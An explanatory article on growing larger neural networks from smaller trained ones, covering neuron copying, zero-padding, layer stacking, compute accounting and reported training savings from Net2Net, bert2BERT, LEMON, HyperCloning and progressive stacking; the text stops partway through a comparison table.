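# Growing larger neural networks from smaller trained ones

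## What it means to grow a trained network

Growing a neural network means building a larger network from a smaller trained one and then continuing to train it. Developers usually start each new network from random numbers, even when they have a smaller network of the same design that already does much of the job. Growth might let them skip part of the training, which for Meta's Llama 4 took more than 7 million hours of GPU time, according to *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (Bu, 2025).

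### Weights, layers and blocks

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in numbers that encode an image or text and outputs others, such as a probability for each possible next word. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, likens training to fitting a line through data points. One chooses a formula with free parameters and adjusts them until it fits the data, and the concept is the same with billions of parameters.

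The weights are arranged in layers. A simple layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each entry of the result. The next layer receives φ(Wh), each entry of which is the output of one unit, or neuron. Width is the number of units in each layer, and depth is the number of layers.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table called the embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of blocks with the same structure. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A transformer's "layers" are usually these blocks.

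A block computes a new list F(x) from its input x and outputs the sum, x + F(x). This is called a residual connection. If F is always zero, the block outputs x unchanged, so adding it to a trained network does not change the network's output.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates the number of parameters in a transformer, excluding embeddings, as about 12 × depth × width². Four of the twelve come from the attention matrices and eight from the feed-forward part, whose inner layer is usually four times as wide as the block. Doubling the depth therefore doubles the parameter count, while doubling the width quadruples it.加Multiplying the width by about 1.4 at the same depth doubles the count.

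### Training

A language model is trained to lower a score called the cross-entropy loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3.

Training then repeats one step many thousands of times. The computer runs a batch of text through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards through the layers to find how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. A program called the optimizer then adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Common optimizers such as Adam also store running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, called the optimizer state, and use them to set the size of the next adjustment.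 A developer who publishes a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) may well leave out the optimizer state, in which case anyone who enlarges the network has to do without it.

Training usually starts from random weights. If all the weights started at zero, the units in a layer would receive identical updates and stay identical, so a layer of a thousand units would be no more useful than a single unit. Growth replaces most or all of the random weights with weights derived from a trained network. As we will see, the problem of identical units returns when the new weights are copies of the trained ones.

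The size of the nudges is the learning rate, which follows a schedule over the run. Kaplan and colleagues raised the rate over the first 3,000 steps and then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. This cosine schedule was long the usual choice, but it requires the developer to fix the length of the run in advance. The warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids this because the rate climbs briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and drops only in a final phase, which the developer can begin at any time. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, chose it partly because one long run then yields checkpoints that can be used in place of many shorter runs.

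The learning-rate schedule matters for growth because a finished model normally comes from the end of the schedule's decay, when the rate is tiny. Training the model further requires raising the rate again, which can undo some of what it learned. Growing from a checkpoint in the constant phase avoids this problem. Bu gives another reason to prefer warmup-stable-decay when the network grows partway through a run. In his convergence analysis, a schedule that declines from the start takes its largest steps on the small network and leaves only small ones for the large network.

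### The price of a training run

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one addition or one multiplication. The count for a transformer is surprisingly simple. As *Kaplan and colleagues* worked out and *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weights model for code, derives again, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token that passes forward through the network. That makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, since it needs one product to find the gradient for the weights and another to find the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the earlier layers need in their turn. So each parameter costs about 6 FLOP per token:

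training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, this gives 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Dividing compute by hardware speed gives the training time, as in EleutherAI's guide to transformer arithmetic. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 83 hours.

The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another inside attention, which grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the ratio of this omitted work to the rest as roughly the text length divided by eight times the width. For a model 8,000 units wide, the two are equal when the training passages are about 64,000 tokens long. For a small model of width 768 and passages of 1,024 tokens, the omitted work is about a sixth of the rest. That is tolerable for our purposes,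 but a saving of a few per cent on a small model means little if it was computed with this rule.

The rule also raises the question of how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) looks for the token-to-parameter ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues had thought that most extra compute should go into larger models, with the data growing slowly. DeepMind's later Chinchilla scaling laws put the optimum at about 20 tokens per parameter. This is now the usual reference point, and the example above uses exactly 20.

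At a constant 20 tokens per parameter, a model with twice the parameters also trains on twice the tokens, so it takes four times the compute. Training a model half the size of its successor therefore takes a quarter of the successor's compute, and training one a tenth the size takes a hundredth. Counting the smaller model's compute makes a large difference to the total at half the size, but very little at a tenth.

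Many developers go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run than a large one of equal quality. Such a model is called overtrained, which means only that a larger model could have reached the same loss with less training compute. Liew and Kato note that even quite small models now train on trillions of tokens. At 1 trillion tokens, our model of 1 billion parameters would have 1,000 tokens per parameter and use fifty times the training compute of the compute-optimal run.

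### Growth operators

Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, define a growth operator as a map M from the weights of a smaller network to the weights of a larger one:

Θ(new) = M(Θ)

Here Θ is all the weights of the smaller network, the source model, and Θ(new) is the starting weights of the larger network, the grown model. M can be a simple rule, such as "use every layer twice", or it can be learned in a short training run. After applying M, one trains the grown model as usual. Papers also call the two models teacher and student, or base and target, and often call the whole procedure warmstarting.

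Growth has helped if the grown model reaches the loss of a scratch baseline with less compute, or reaches a lower loss with the same compute. A scratch baseline is a network of the same size as the grown model, trained from random weights. Comparing the grown model only with its smaller source is not enough, because larger models generally outperform smaller ones.

The growth factor is the grown model's parameter count divided by the source model's. Researchers differ on whether to include the embedding, and the choice matters for small models. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 blocks with about 85 million parameters in total, and an embedding with about 39 million more. Doubling its blocks to 24 gives a growth factor of 2 without the embedding, which is how Liew and Kato count, and about 1.7 with it. In large models the embedding is a small share of the total, so the two figures are nearly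 equal.

### Reusing a finished model and planning to grow

A developer can come to growth in two quite different positions.

In the first case, the source model already exists, trained for its own sake and perhaps released publicly, and a developer now wants a larger one. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) study this case in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* They treat the compute used to train the source as unknown and don't count it, because outsiders often get only a checkpoint. The developer has to start from a possibly overtrained model whose learning rate has fully decayed, without its optimizer state.

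Suppose instead that the developer wants only the large model and decides in advance to train a small one for the first part of the run. This is progressive training, and Bu's paper is an example. The developer chooses the small model's size and the moment of the switch, and can keep the learning rate high and the optimizer state intact. The small model's compute is now plainly part of the bill. If the run takes T steps of B tokens each and the switch comes at step τ, Bu's formula for the total is

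6B × [τ × N(small) + (T − τ) × N(large)]

against 6BT × N(large) for a run at full size throughout. In our example of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, training a half-sized model for the first half of the run brings the total down from 1.2 × 10²⁰ to 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a saving of a quarter. This is bookkeeping. It gives the price of the run and leaves open whether the final loss is as good.

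The saving from growing a model can depend heavily on whether the source model's training compute is counted. Suppose a source model of 500 million parameters was trained on 10 billion tokens, using 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Someone doubles it to 1 billion parameters, and the grown model needs 14 billion tokens to match a baseline trained from scratch on 20 billion. The saving is 30 per cent if the source's compute is left out and 5 per cent if it is included. Either figure can be correct, depending on why the source was trained. A company that has already sold the small model to customers can fairly leave out its training compute, but a company that trained it only as a stepping stone has to include it. Many published savings are calculated one way or the other, and it would be wrong to compare the two kinds directly.

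### From frozen units to Net2Net

The idea is older than large language models. In 1989, Fahlman and Lebiere's *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* proposed a network that grows by adding hidden units (units between the inputs and outputs) one at a time. The network starts with no hidden units and its inputs connected directly to its outputs. The algorithm trains these connections until the error stops falling. It then trains a candidate unit, not yet connected to the outputs, so that the unit's output correlates as strongly as possible with the remaining error. When the correlation stops improving, the algorithm adds the unit to the network, permanently freezes its input weights, and retrains the output connections. It repeats this cycle until the error is small enough.

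They froze the old units because of what they called the moving target problem. When all the weights in a network change at once, every hidden unit has to adapt to others that are also changing, and much of the adjustment is wasted. In their main test, a network had to separate two interlocking spirals made of 194 points. Cascade-correlation needed about 19 million multiply-and-add operations on average over 100 trials, compared with about 438 million for the best earlier result, which used a fixed network. This comparison with other people's runs on a toy problem is no reason to expect a 23-fold gain on a language model. But part of the gain came from doing much of the training while the network was still small, an effect that Bu's formula also captures.

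Freezing the old units also kept them from adjusting to the new ones. In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) instead trained all the weights together. They first enlarged image-recognition networks so that the larger network initially computed exactly, or very nearly, what the smaller one had. In their view, earlier methods had to protect trained units from the disruption caused by random new ones, and an enlargement that leaves the output unchanged causes no such disruption. Nearly all later work on growth also trains all the weights, but not all of it preserves the output.

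### An old idea with an uncertain place in practice

Chen and colleagues complained that researchers train one network after another, each a variation on the last, but start each from scratch, and each may take weeks to train. Eight years later, Wang and colleagues made the same complaint about language models. Developers typically train each new model in a family such as GPT from scratch, even though it is often a scaled-up version of its predecessor.

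Researchers disagree about how common growth is in production. Mallik and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that it remains largely absent from production pipelines. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), published a month later, calls growth "increasingly common" and even "an open secret". Its solid examples, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE, are mostly conversions of ordinary networks into mixtures of experts, which have several parallel sub-networks per layer and use only a few of them for each token. Its remark about GPT-4 is weaker evidence. OpenAI disclosed that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller training runs, but such predictions don't require reusing any of the smaller models' weights. Judging by the published record, we are inclined to think that Mallik and colleagues are right about ordinary networks, though the leading laboratories may be using growth without publishing it.

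If growth works, it is puzzling that it is so rarely used, though there may be good reasons. The savings could shrink at scale, or vanish once we count the compute used to train the source model. The answer would matter beyond the finances of a few companies, because some forecasters expect AI systems to take over building their successors, and each successor's training time would then partly determine how quickly the next one arrives. So we want to know how much compute growing a network saves, under what conditions, and whether the saving is large enough to change how fast one AI model can produce the next.

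## Widening a network by copying its neurons

The simplest way to widen a trained layer is to add copies of units it already contains. In *Net2Net*, Chen and colleagues showed how to do this without changing the network's output. Let f(x; θ) be the output of the source model, with weights θ, for an input x, and let g(x; θ′) be the output of the larger network with weights θ′. A growth operator is function-preserving if the weights θ′ it produces satisfy

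f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′) for every x

Matching the source's loss or test accuracy is not enough, because the larger network may get different examples wrong. The condition applies only before further training begins. Two larger networks can both satisfy it and then learn at quite different speeds, because the gradient depends on the individual weights as well as on the network's output.

### Copying one unit

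Suppose a layer has n units and we want q. Net2Net keeps the n units and, for each of the q − n new places, picks one of the existing units at random to copy. The same unit can come up more than once. Each copy gets the incoming weights of its original, so it computes the same value on every input. Finally, the operator divides the original's outgoing weights by the number of units that now compute that value, and gives the result to each of them. If unit j in the wide layer comes from unit s(j) in the narrow one, and r(j) units share that origin, then

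incoming weights of j = old incoming weights of s(j)

outgoing weights of j = old outgoing weights of s(j) ÷ r(j)

The next layer now adds up r equal values, each with 1/r of the old weight, and gets the old sum.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. ReLU is a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 2x2), h2 = ReLU(3x1 − x2), y = 4h1 + 2h2

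At x = (1, 1), h1 is 3 and h2 is 2, so y = 4 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 16. If we copy h1 and give each copy an outgoing weight of 2 instead of the single 4, the output is 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 16. At x = (1, −1), h1 is 0 and h2 is 4, and both networks output 8. Copying h1 increases the number of weights from six to nine but doesn't change the output for any input, because the two copies always have the same value and their outgoing weights add up to the original 4.

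When several layers grow at once, the operator has to track which units are copies of which. If unit 7 of one layer is a copy of unit 2, the operator must treat the next layer's seventh input as a copy of its second. It must also copy any other number attached to unit 2, such as a learned multiplier that rescales the unit's output, to unit 7.

### Why the copies stay identical

Suppose the correct output at x = (1, 1) is 20, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − 20)². The loss then changes with y at a rate of 16 − 20 = −4. For both copies of h1, the gradient for the outgoing weight is this rate times the unit's value, or −4 × 3 = −12. The gradient for the incoming weights is the rate times the outgoing weight times the inputs, or −4 × 2 × (1, 1) = (−8, −8), which is also the same for both copies. With a learning rate of 0.01, both outgoing weights move from 2 to 2.12, and both sets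 of incoming weights move from (1, 2) to (1.08, 2.08). The copies are still identical, so they will also receive identical updates at every later step.

Two units with the same incoming weights are equivalent to one unit with the sum of their outgoing weights. So the network with three hidden units can compute only what a network with two could, however long we train it.

Net2Net adds a little noise to every copy except the first. The copies can then learn different things, but the widened network only approximately matches its source. Chen and colleagues considered the noise unnecessary if training already uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step and so gives the copies different gradients.

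Wang, Su and colleagues (2023), in *LEMON*, kept the exact match but separated the copies by splitting the outgoing weight unequally. In the example, the copies could have outgoing weights of 3 and 1, which still gives 9 + 3 + 4 = 16. The gradients for the incoming weights are now (−12, −12) for one copy and (−4, −4) for the other. After one step the copies have begun to diverge, with incoming weights of (1.12, 2.12) and (1.04, 2.04).

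This calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam divides each adjustment by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so on its first step gradients of −12 and −4 produce the same adjustment, and the copies separate only slowly. When a unit has many outgoing weights, splitting each one in a different ratio helps because the two copies' gradients then differ by more than a constant factor. LEMON's settings split the weights this way. For image models, a copy gets half of each old outgoing weight plus a small random number, and the original keeps the remainder.

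### Net2Net's test on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tested widening on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an image-recognition network called Inception. They first trained a narrow version with √0.3, or about 55 per cent, of the usual number of channels (this network's equivalent of units) in each layer of its main modules, so most layers had 30 per cent of the usual parameters. They then widened it to the standard size and continued training, starting at about a tenth of the narrow network's initial learning rate. For comparison, they trained a standard network from random weights, and another that kept the trained weights but filled the added width with random ones.

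The network widened by copying reached its final validation accuracy after about 3 million minibatches. A baseline trained from scratch needed about 5 million to reach the same accuracy, so copying cut the number of minibatches by roughly 40 per cent. Random padding was slower than copying. The grown network ended no worse than the baseline, which suggests that starting small did no lasting harm.

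The 40 per cent figure excludes the training of the narrow network, and it comes from a single pair of network sizes. Chen and colleagues also widened the standard Inception network by a factor of √2, and the result learned faster than the standard network. They lacked the resources to train the larger network from scratch, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from growing the network and how much from its larger size.

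### Padding with zeros

One can also add a unit without copying an existing one. Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, enlarge the weight matrices and fill some of the new entries with zeros. In the simplest case, the new unit's incoming weights are arbitrary and its outgoing weights are zero, so its output doesn't reach the next layer.

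Adding h3 = ReLU(−x1 + 2x2) to the original example with an outgoing weight of 0 leaves the output unchanged. At x = (1, 1), h3 is 1 and y is still 16. The gradient for the new outgoing weight is −4 × 1 = −4, so one training step moves it from 0 to 0.04. The incoming weights have a gradient of zero on that first step and start to move on the second. The new unit differs from the others from the beginning, so this avoids the problem of identical units. If the incoming weights were also zero, the unit's value and all its gradients would be zero, and it would never learn.

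Gesmundo and Maile prove that zero-padding preserves the function for six separate ways of enlarging a transformer, which can be combined freely. They report no training runs, so their paper gives no evidence on whether zero-padding is faster or slower than copying. Copying at least starts the new units with features the source network has already learned, whereas zero-padding normally starts them with random ones.

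### What transformers complicate

The feed-forward part of a transformer block has the same form as our small example, with one inner layer between an input and an output. A developer can widen that inner layer in the same way, and could do so in only some of the blocks. Other parts of a transformer need more care to widen.

Three methods adapt neuron copying to transformers. *bert2BERT* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) applies Net2Net's rule to BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words, and to a small GPT model. LEMON handles a wider range of designs and sizes. *Scaling Smart* (Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduces HyperCloning, a method developed at Apple for models that predict the next word.

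The residual stream is the running list of numbers to which each block adds its result. Entry 5 of a block's result always adds to entry 5 of the stream, so if entry 513 is a copy of entry 5 in one block, it has to be a copy of entry 5 in every other block and in the embedding. Otherwise the sums would mix unrelated quantities. bert2BERT therefore uses the same choice of copies on both sides of each residual connection. Zero-padding has a similar constraint. Gesmundo and Maile widen the stream in all blocks at once and put zeros in every matrix that writes to the new entries, which keeps those entries at zero. The matrices that read from the new entries can contain any values.

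Transformers repeatedly normalize the stream. The classic method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. It usually adds a learned constant too. With gains of 1 and no added constant, a stream of (3, 5) has mean 4 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (−1, 1). Copying both entries gives (3, 5, 3, 5), which has the same mean and standard deviation and becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1). But copying only the first entry gives (3, 5, 3), which changes the mean and standard deviation, so the result is about (−0.7, 1.4, −0.7).

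Copying neurons leaves a network's output unchanged when the width grows by a whole multiple and changes it slightly otherwise. bert2BERT uses copying even when the result is inexact. When Chen and colleagues widened a BERT model from 512 to 768, its loss rose from 1.67 to 1.70. When they doubled the width from 384 to 768, the loss stayed at 1.89. The 0.03 rise is tiny next to the loss of about 10.4 for random weights. Putting the 512-wide model's trained weights into the larger matrices and filling the rest at random gave a loss of 6.45.

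LEMON removes the error by filling the extra places with the mean of the existing entries. The stream (3, 5) becomes (3, 5, 4). The mean is still 4, so the new entry becomes zero when LayerNorm subtracts the mean. The standard deviation falls to √(2/3) of its old value, which makes the old entries come out too large, so LEMON multiplies their gains by √(2/3) to compensate. For growth of less than double, the general factor is √(old width / new width). This works if normalization comes before each part of a block, as in GPT models. In the original BERT design, normalization comes after the residual sum, and LEMON can only multiply the width by a whole number.

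Many newer models, such as Llama, use RMSNorm, which divides by the root of the mean square without subtracting the mean. Padding the stream with zeros leaves the sum of squares unchanged but spreads it over more entries. Gesmundo and Maile correct for this with a square-root factor, and LEMON uses the same one.

Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head turns every token's list into a query, a key and a value. It scores one token against another by multiplying the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the square root of the key's length. It then averages the values, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. An output matrix combines the results from all the heads. The easy way to widen attention is to copy whole heads and split their outgoing weights in the output matrix between the copies, as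 if each head were a unit. bert2BERT and LEMON do this, and HyperCloning allows it.

Attention divides the dot product of each query and key by the square root of the head's length, so lengthening the heads requires a correction. If we copy every entry of the queries and keys, the dot product doubles but the divisor grows only by a factor of √2, so the scores come out √2 times too large. HyperCloning corrects this by dividing the queries by √2. If we pad the keys with zeros instead, the dot product stays the same while the divisor grows, so the scores come out too small. Gesmundo and Maile therefore scale the existing keys up.

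**Tied embeddings.** Many language models use their embedding table again at the output, where they score each candidate token by multiplying its embedding by the final state of the stream, entry by entry, and adding up the products. If the width has been doubled by copying, the embedding and the final state both contain every entry twice, so every score doubles. A token that was twice as likely as another would become four times as likely. Halving the output table's weights would correct this, but if the table is shared, it would also halve the input, so LEMON halves the weights of the last normalization layer instead. Growing the width from 512 to 768 doesn't require this step, because LEMON's extra entries are zero by the time the tokens are scored.

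### What bert2BERT and LEMON saved

In the main bert2BERT experiment, Chen and colleagues widened a 12-layer BERT model from 512 to 768 hidden units, which increased its size from 54 million to 110 million parameters. They trained it on English Wikipedia and a corpus of books. Training the larger model from scratch took 7.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Copying the smaller model's neurons and dividing their outgoing weights equally among the copies reached the same loss with 30 per cent less compute, not counting the compute used to train the smaller model.

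They saved more with a method that isn't function-preserving. They filled the added width with weights from the next layer up instead of copying units from the same layer. The grown model started with a higher loss but learned faster, and the saving rose to 38 per cent. They suggest that this worked better because the new units are no longer identical to old ones and because the higher layer may contain useful knowledge. Weights from the layer below should make the units differ just as well, but they worked less well, so symmetry breaking is probably not the whole explanation. Training only parts of the network at first raised the saving to 45 per cent. For the GPT model, using weights from the next layer saved 47 per cent without this initial phase.

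A smaller source model helped less. With a 6-layer source of 35 million parameters, the full method saved 24 per cent, while copying in the source's weights and filling the rest at random saved nothing.

Wang and colleagues tested LEMON by making networks both wider and deeper. An image transformer grown from 6 blocks of width 512 to 12 blocks of width 768 needed 57 per cent fewer passes through the data (130 instead of 300) to match the ImageNet accuracy of one trained from scratch. For BERT models of the same sizes, the saving in training was 33 per cent, or 26 per cent when the smaller model was only 384 wide. These figures also exclude the training of the smaller model.

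Part of LEMON's saving came from its learning rate schedule. Net2Net had used a tenth of the usual rate, on the grounds that the grown network was already well into training. Wang and colleagues found that lower peak rates gave a lower training loss but worse accuracy on new images, so they kept the usual peak and made the rate fall faster. Although the grown model started out computing the same function as the smaller one, it lost accuracy early in training before recovering, and it lost more at higher rates.

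### HyperCloning

HyperCloning multiplies the width by a whole number, which avoids the problem with LayerNorm. Consider one linear layer inside the network, y = Wx + b, and suppose we double the width. The input arrives as two copies of x, and the layer has to produce two copies of y. HyperCloning builds the new matrix from four blocks, each the size of W:

top half = [W/2 + η₁, W/2 − η₁]

bottom half = [W/2 + η₂, W/2 − η₂]

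Here η₁ and η₂ are matrices of random noise. The top half computes (W/2 + η₁)x + (W/2 − η₁)x = Wx. The noise cancels because both halves of the input are x, and the same happens in the bottom half with η₂. Adding b to each half gives two copies of y. For example, if W is the number 6 and x is 2, noise of 0.5 and 1 gives the rows [3.5, 2.5] and [4, 2]. Multiplying either row by the input (2, 2) gives 12.

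The embedding, where only the output widens, becomes two copies of W stacked vertically. The final layer, where only the input widens, becomes [W/2, W/2], again with optional noise. The method repeats the position information in the same way.

Samragh and colleagues compared four versions of the block matrix on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. They tested two constructions, each with and without noise. One was the construction above, with W/2 in every block, and the other put W in the top-left and bottom-right blocks and zeros elsewhere. All four versions preserve the function and beat random weights. The versions with W/2 in every block did best, and noise hardly improved them, so Samragh and colleagues left it out.

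This is surprising because the version without noise uses the equal split that should keep copies identical. Samragh and colleagues tracked the similarity between duplicated weights and found that it fell during training in most of the layers they examined. In a grown model with 2.9 billion parameters, half of the singular values of the copied matrices were zero at the start, a sign of redundant weights, but by the end of training the singular values resembled those of a network trained from scratch. They suggest that dropout separated the copies, but they did not isolate the cause. The argument about identical gradients holds only if training treats the copies exactly alike, which it evidently did not do in these runs.

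It is unclear whether splitting unequally helps in practice. Wang and colleagues found that both of bert2BERT's ways of widening did worse than training from scratch for image transformers, whereas equal splits worked well for BERT and for HyperCloning's language models. We would still split unequally or add noise that cancels out, because either adds almost no work and relying on accidental differences between copies seems unwise.

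For their main experiments, Samragh and colleagues doubled the width of three language models and kept the depth the same:

| Source model | Source's training tokens | Grown model | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 30 billion | OPT-1.3B | 1,024 to 2,048 |
| Pythia-410M | 250 billion | Pythia-1.4B | 1,024 to 2,048 |
| OLMo-1B | 2.4 trillion | OLMo-2.9B | 2,048 to 4,096 |

Each grown model was compared with a baseline trained from scratch with the same learning rate, batch size and data order. The grown models reached the baselines' final accuracy, averaged over ten benchmark tasks, between 2.2 and 4 times as fast, and they finished with higher accuracy. The grown OLMo model lost some of its inherited ability early in training, as LEMON's image models had, and later regained it.

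These speedups leave out the compute used to train the source model. Samragh and colleagues downloaded the Pythia and OLMo sources, but trained the small OPT model themselves because the public version had extra layers. The grown OLMo model trained on about 250 billion tokens, roughly a tenth as many as its source. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the source took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, and training the grown model took about 4.4 × 10²¹ more. Anyone who had to train OLMo-1B first would use about four times as much compute in total as the scratch baseline. The source had also trained on far more text than the baseline, which may account for much of the grown model's lead.

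The quality of the source network matters most early in the larger network's training. Samragh and colleagues grew OPT-1.3B from versions of OPT-350M that had trained on 16, 32 and 64 billion tokens. The versions trained on more tokens gave a better start, but the gap narrowed as training went on. They also built a model with 5.3 billion parameters in two ways, by doubling the width of OPT-1.3B and by quadrupling the width of OPT-350M. Both models learned faster than a network that started from random weights, and the one grown from OPT-1.3B learned fastest.

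## Adding layers by insertion and stacking

A network can also grow deeper at the same width. One way is to insert new layers that do nothing at first, so the output stays the same. The other is to copy trained layers. Copying changes the output and raises the loss for a while, but every layer starts with trained weights.

### Inserting layers that do nothing

In *Net2Net*, Chen and colleagues deepened networks as well as widening them. Take a layer that computes φ(Wh). Their operator puts a new layer with weight matrix U after it, so that the two together compute

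φ(Uφ(Wh))

U starts as the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so any list of numbers multiplied by it stays unchanged. Training can then change U to any value.

The nonlinearity φ now acts twice, so the output stays the same only if the second application has no effect:

φ(φ(v)) = φ(v) for every v

ReLU meets this condition. It turns (3, −2) into (3, 0), and applying it again still gives (3, 0). The logistic sigmoid, which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, does not meet it, because it turns 0 into 0.5 and 0.5 into about 0.62.

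The Inception network that Chen and colleagues used also has batch normalization, which subtracts the mean of each unit's values over a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. This would change the values passing through a new layer even if U were the identity. So they ran training data through the network to estimate the mean and standard deviation, then set the normalization's learned multiplier and constant to undo its effect.

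Each new unit takes its input from a different unit in the layer below, so no two new units are identical and the operator needs no noise. By itself, the operator can only add a layer as wide as the one below, but a developer can then widen that layer by copying units.

Inception contains pairs of layers, one with a tall, narrow filter and one with a short, wide filter. Chen and colleagues added two more pairs wherever one occurred, set up so that they initially did nothing. The deeper network reached good accuracy much faster than an identical one trained from random weights. They then added four pairs to every module of the standard network and reached 78.5 per cent on ImageNet's validation images, a record at the time, but again did not train the same network from scratch for comparison.

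Residual connections make insertion easier. A transformer block adds F(x) to its input x, so a new block returns its input unchanged if F(x) is zero, whatever nonlinearity the block contains. The attention and feed-forward parts each end by multiplying by an output matrix. If both output matrices are zero, F(x) is zero and the block's other weights can have any values.

Such a block can still learn, just as a zero-padded unit can. Its output matrices change on the first training step, and its other weights start changing on the second.

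### Copying trained layers

Suppose a source model has three layers, numbered from the input, and we want six. There are at least three simple ways to order the copies:

| Ordering | Source layer used at each position |
|---|---|
| Stacked | 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 |
| Interleaved | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Last layer repeated | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

If the source has L layers and the grown model has g times as many, then layer i of the grown model is a copy of source layer

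stacked: ((i − 1) mod L) + 1

interleaved: ⌈i ÷ g⌉

Here "mod L" means the remainder after dividing by L, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In the example, L is 3 and g is 2, so the fourth layer is a copy of layer 1 in the stacked order and of layer 2 in the interleaved order.

Researchers have used all three. According to *Efficient Stagewise Pretraining via Progressive Subnetworks* (2024), bert2BERT doubles the depth by stacking, whereas LEMON places new layers close to their source layers. *Landscape-Aware Growing* (2024) describes a run that grew a BERT model from 4 layers to 24 by adding a copy of its last four layers five times, with training in between. In a second run, the researchers tried several ways of adding layers at each enlargement, trained each resulting model for 200 steps, and continued with the one that had the lowest validation loss. This adaptive choice lowered the final loss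 only slightly, from 1.543 to 1.530.

Copying layers usually changes the output. For example, a source network might have two blocks that act on a single number, the first doubling it and the second adding 3. An input of 1 becomes 2 and then 5. Stacking two copies of the network gives 2, 5, 10, 13, while interleaving the copied blocks gives 2, 4, 7, 10. Similarly, stacking a transformer feeds the last block's output into a second copy of the first block, which was trained on embeddings. The loss jumps, and further training has to bring it back down.

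Two copies of a layer placed at different depths diverge during training without any added noise, because they receive different inputs and gradients. Two copies of a neuron in the same layer, by contrast, can receive the same gradients indefinitely.

### Progressive stacking of BERT

In *Efficient Training of BERT by Progressively Stacking*, Gong, He and colleagues (2019) arrived at stacking by plotting which tokens each attention head focused on in a trained 12-layer BERT model. Most heads focused on neighbouring tokens, the special token at the start of the text, or both. Many heads in layers 8, 10 and 12 looked very similar to heads in layers 2, 4 and 6. If upper and lower layers do similar work, copies of the lower layers should be a good starting point for the upper ones. The main plots show only one randomly chosen sentence, so they suggest the similarity between layers but don't measure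 it.

They trained a 3-layer model for 50,000 steps, stacked it to 6 layers and trained it for 70,000 more, then stacked it to 12 layers and trained it for the last 280,000. At each switch they kept the learning rate but reset the optimizer state. The baseline was a 12-layer model trained from scratch for the same total of 400,000 steps.

The stacked run took 338 hours, including the time spent on the small models, and the baseline took 441 hours on the same kind of hardware. Stacking therefore saved 23 per cent of the time, and the two runs reached a similar validation loss. The stacked model also scored slightly higher on GLUE, a collection of language tests, with 78.4 against 77.4.

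Most of the saving came from running a smaller network early on. If training one layer for one step counts as one unit of work, the stacked schedule takes 3.93 million units and the baseline 4.8 million, or 18 per cent fewer. Stacking therefore had to let the 12-layer model catch up with the baseline despite 120,000 fewer steps at full depth, which it did, but it did not have to make the model learn much faster than usual.

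Gong and colleagues also tried the function-preserving alternative on the same schedule. They kept the trained lower layers, set the output matrices of the new upper layers to zero, and initialized the other weights in those layers randomly. This version learned slowly and saved no time, and adding noise to the zeros did not help. The attention heads in the new layers did not develop the patterns that the stacked heads had. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the zero outputs, because the stacked layers also had trained weights.

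The saving also depended on when they stacked. They saved a copy of the 3-layer model every 10,000 steps, stacked each copy into a 6-layer model, trained it for another 10,000 steps, and compared it with a 6-layer model trained from scratch. They repeated the test from 6 to 12 layers. Stacking gave a significant speedup only up to a certain point in training, which came later for the deeper model. A shallow model's loss eventually stops falling at a level that a deeper model can get below, so training the shallow model past that point wastes time.

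### Four families of operator compared

In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested growth on Llama-like language models with up to 7 billion parameters, compared with 110 million in BERT-Base. They first sorted the existing operators into four families and applied each to both depth and width. The speedups below are relative to training from scratch, and a negative number means the grown model was slower to train.

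| Family | How it sets the new weights | Speedup from adding depth | Speedup from adding width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Copies layers or splits neurons | 49.1% | −0.7% |
| Learned | Applies a trained linear map to the old weights | 48.6% | −15.4% |
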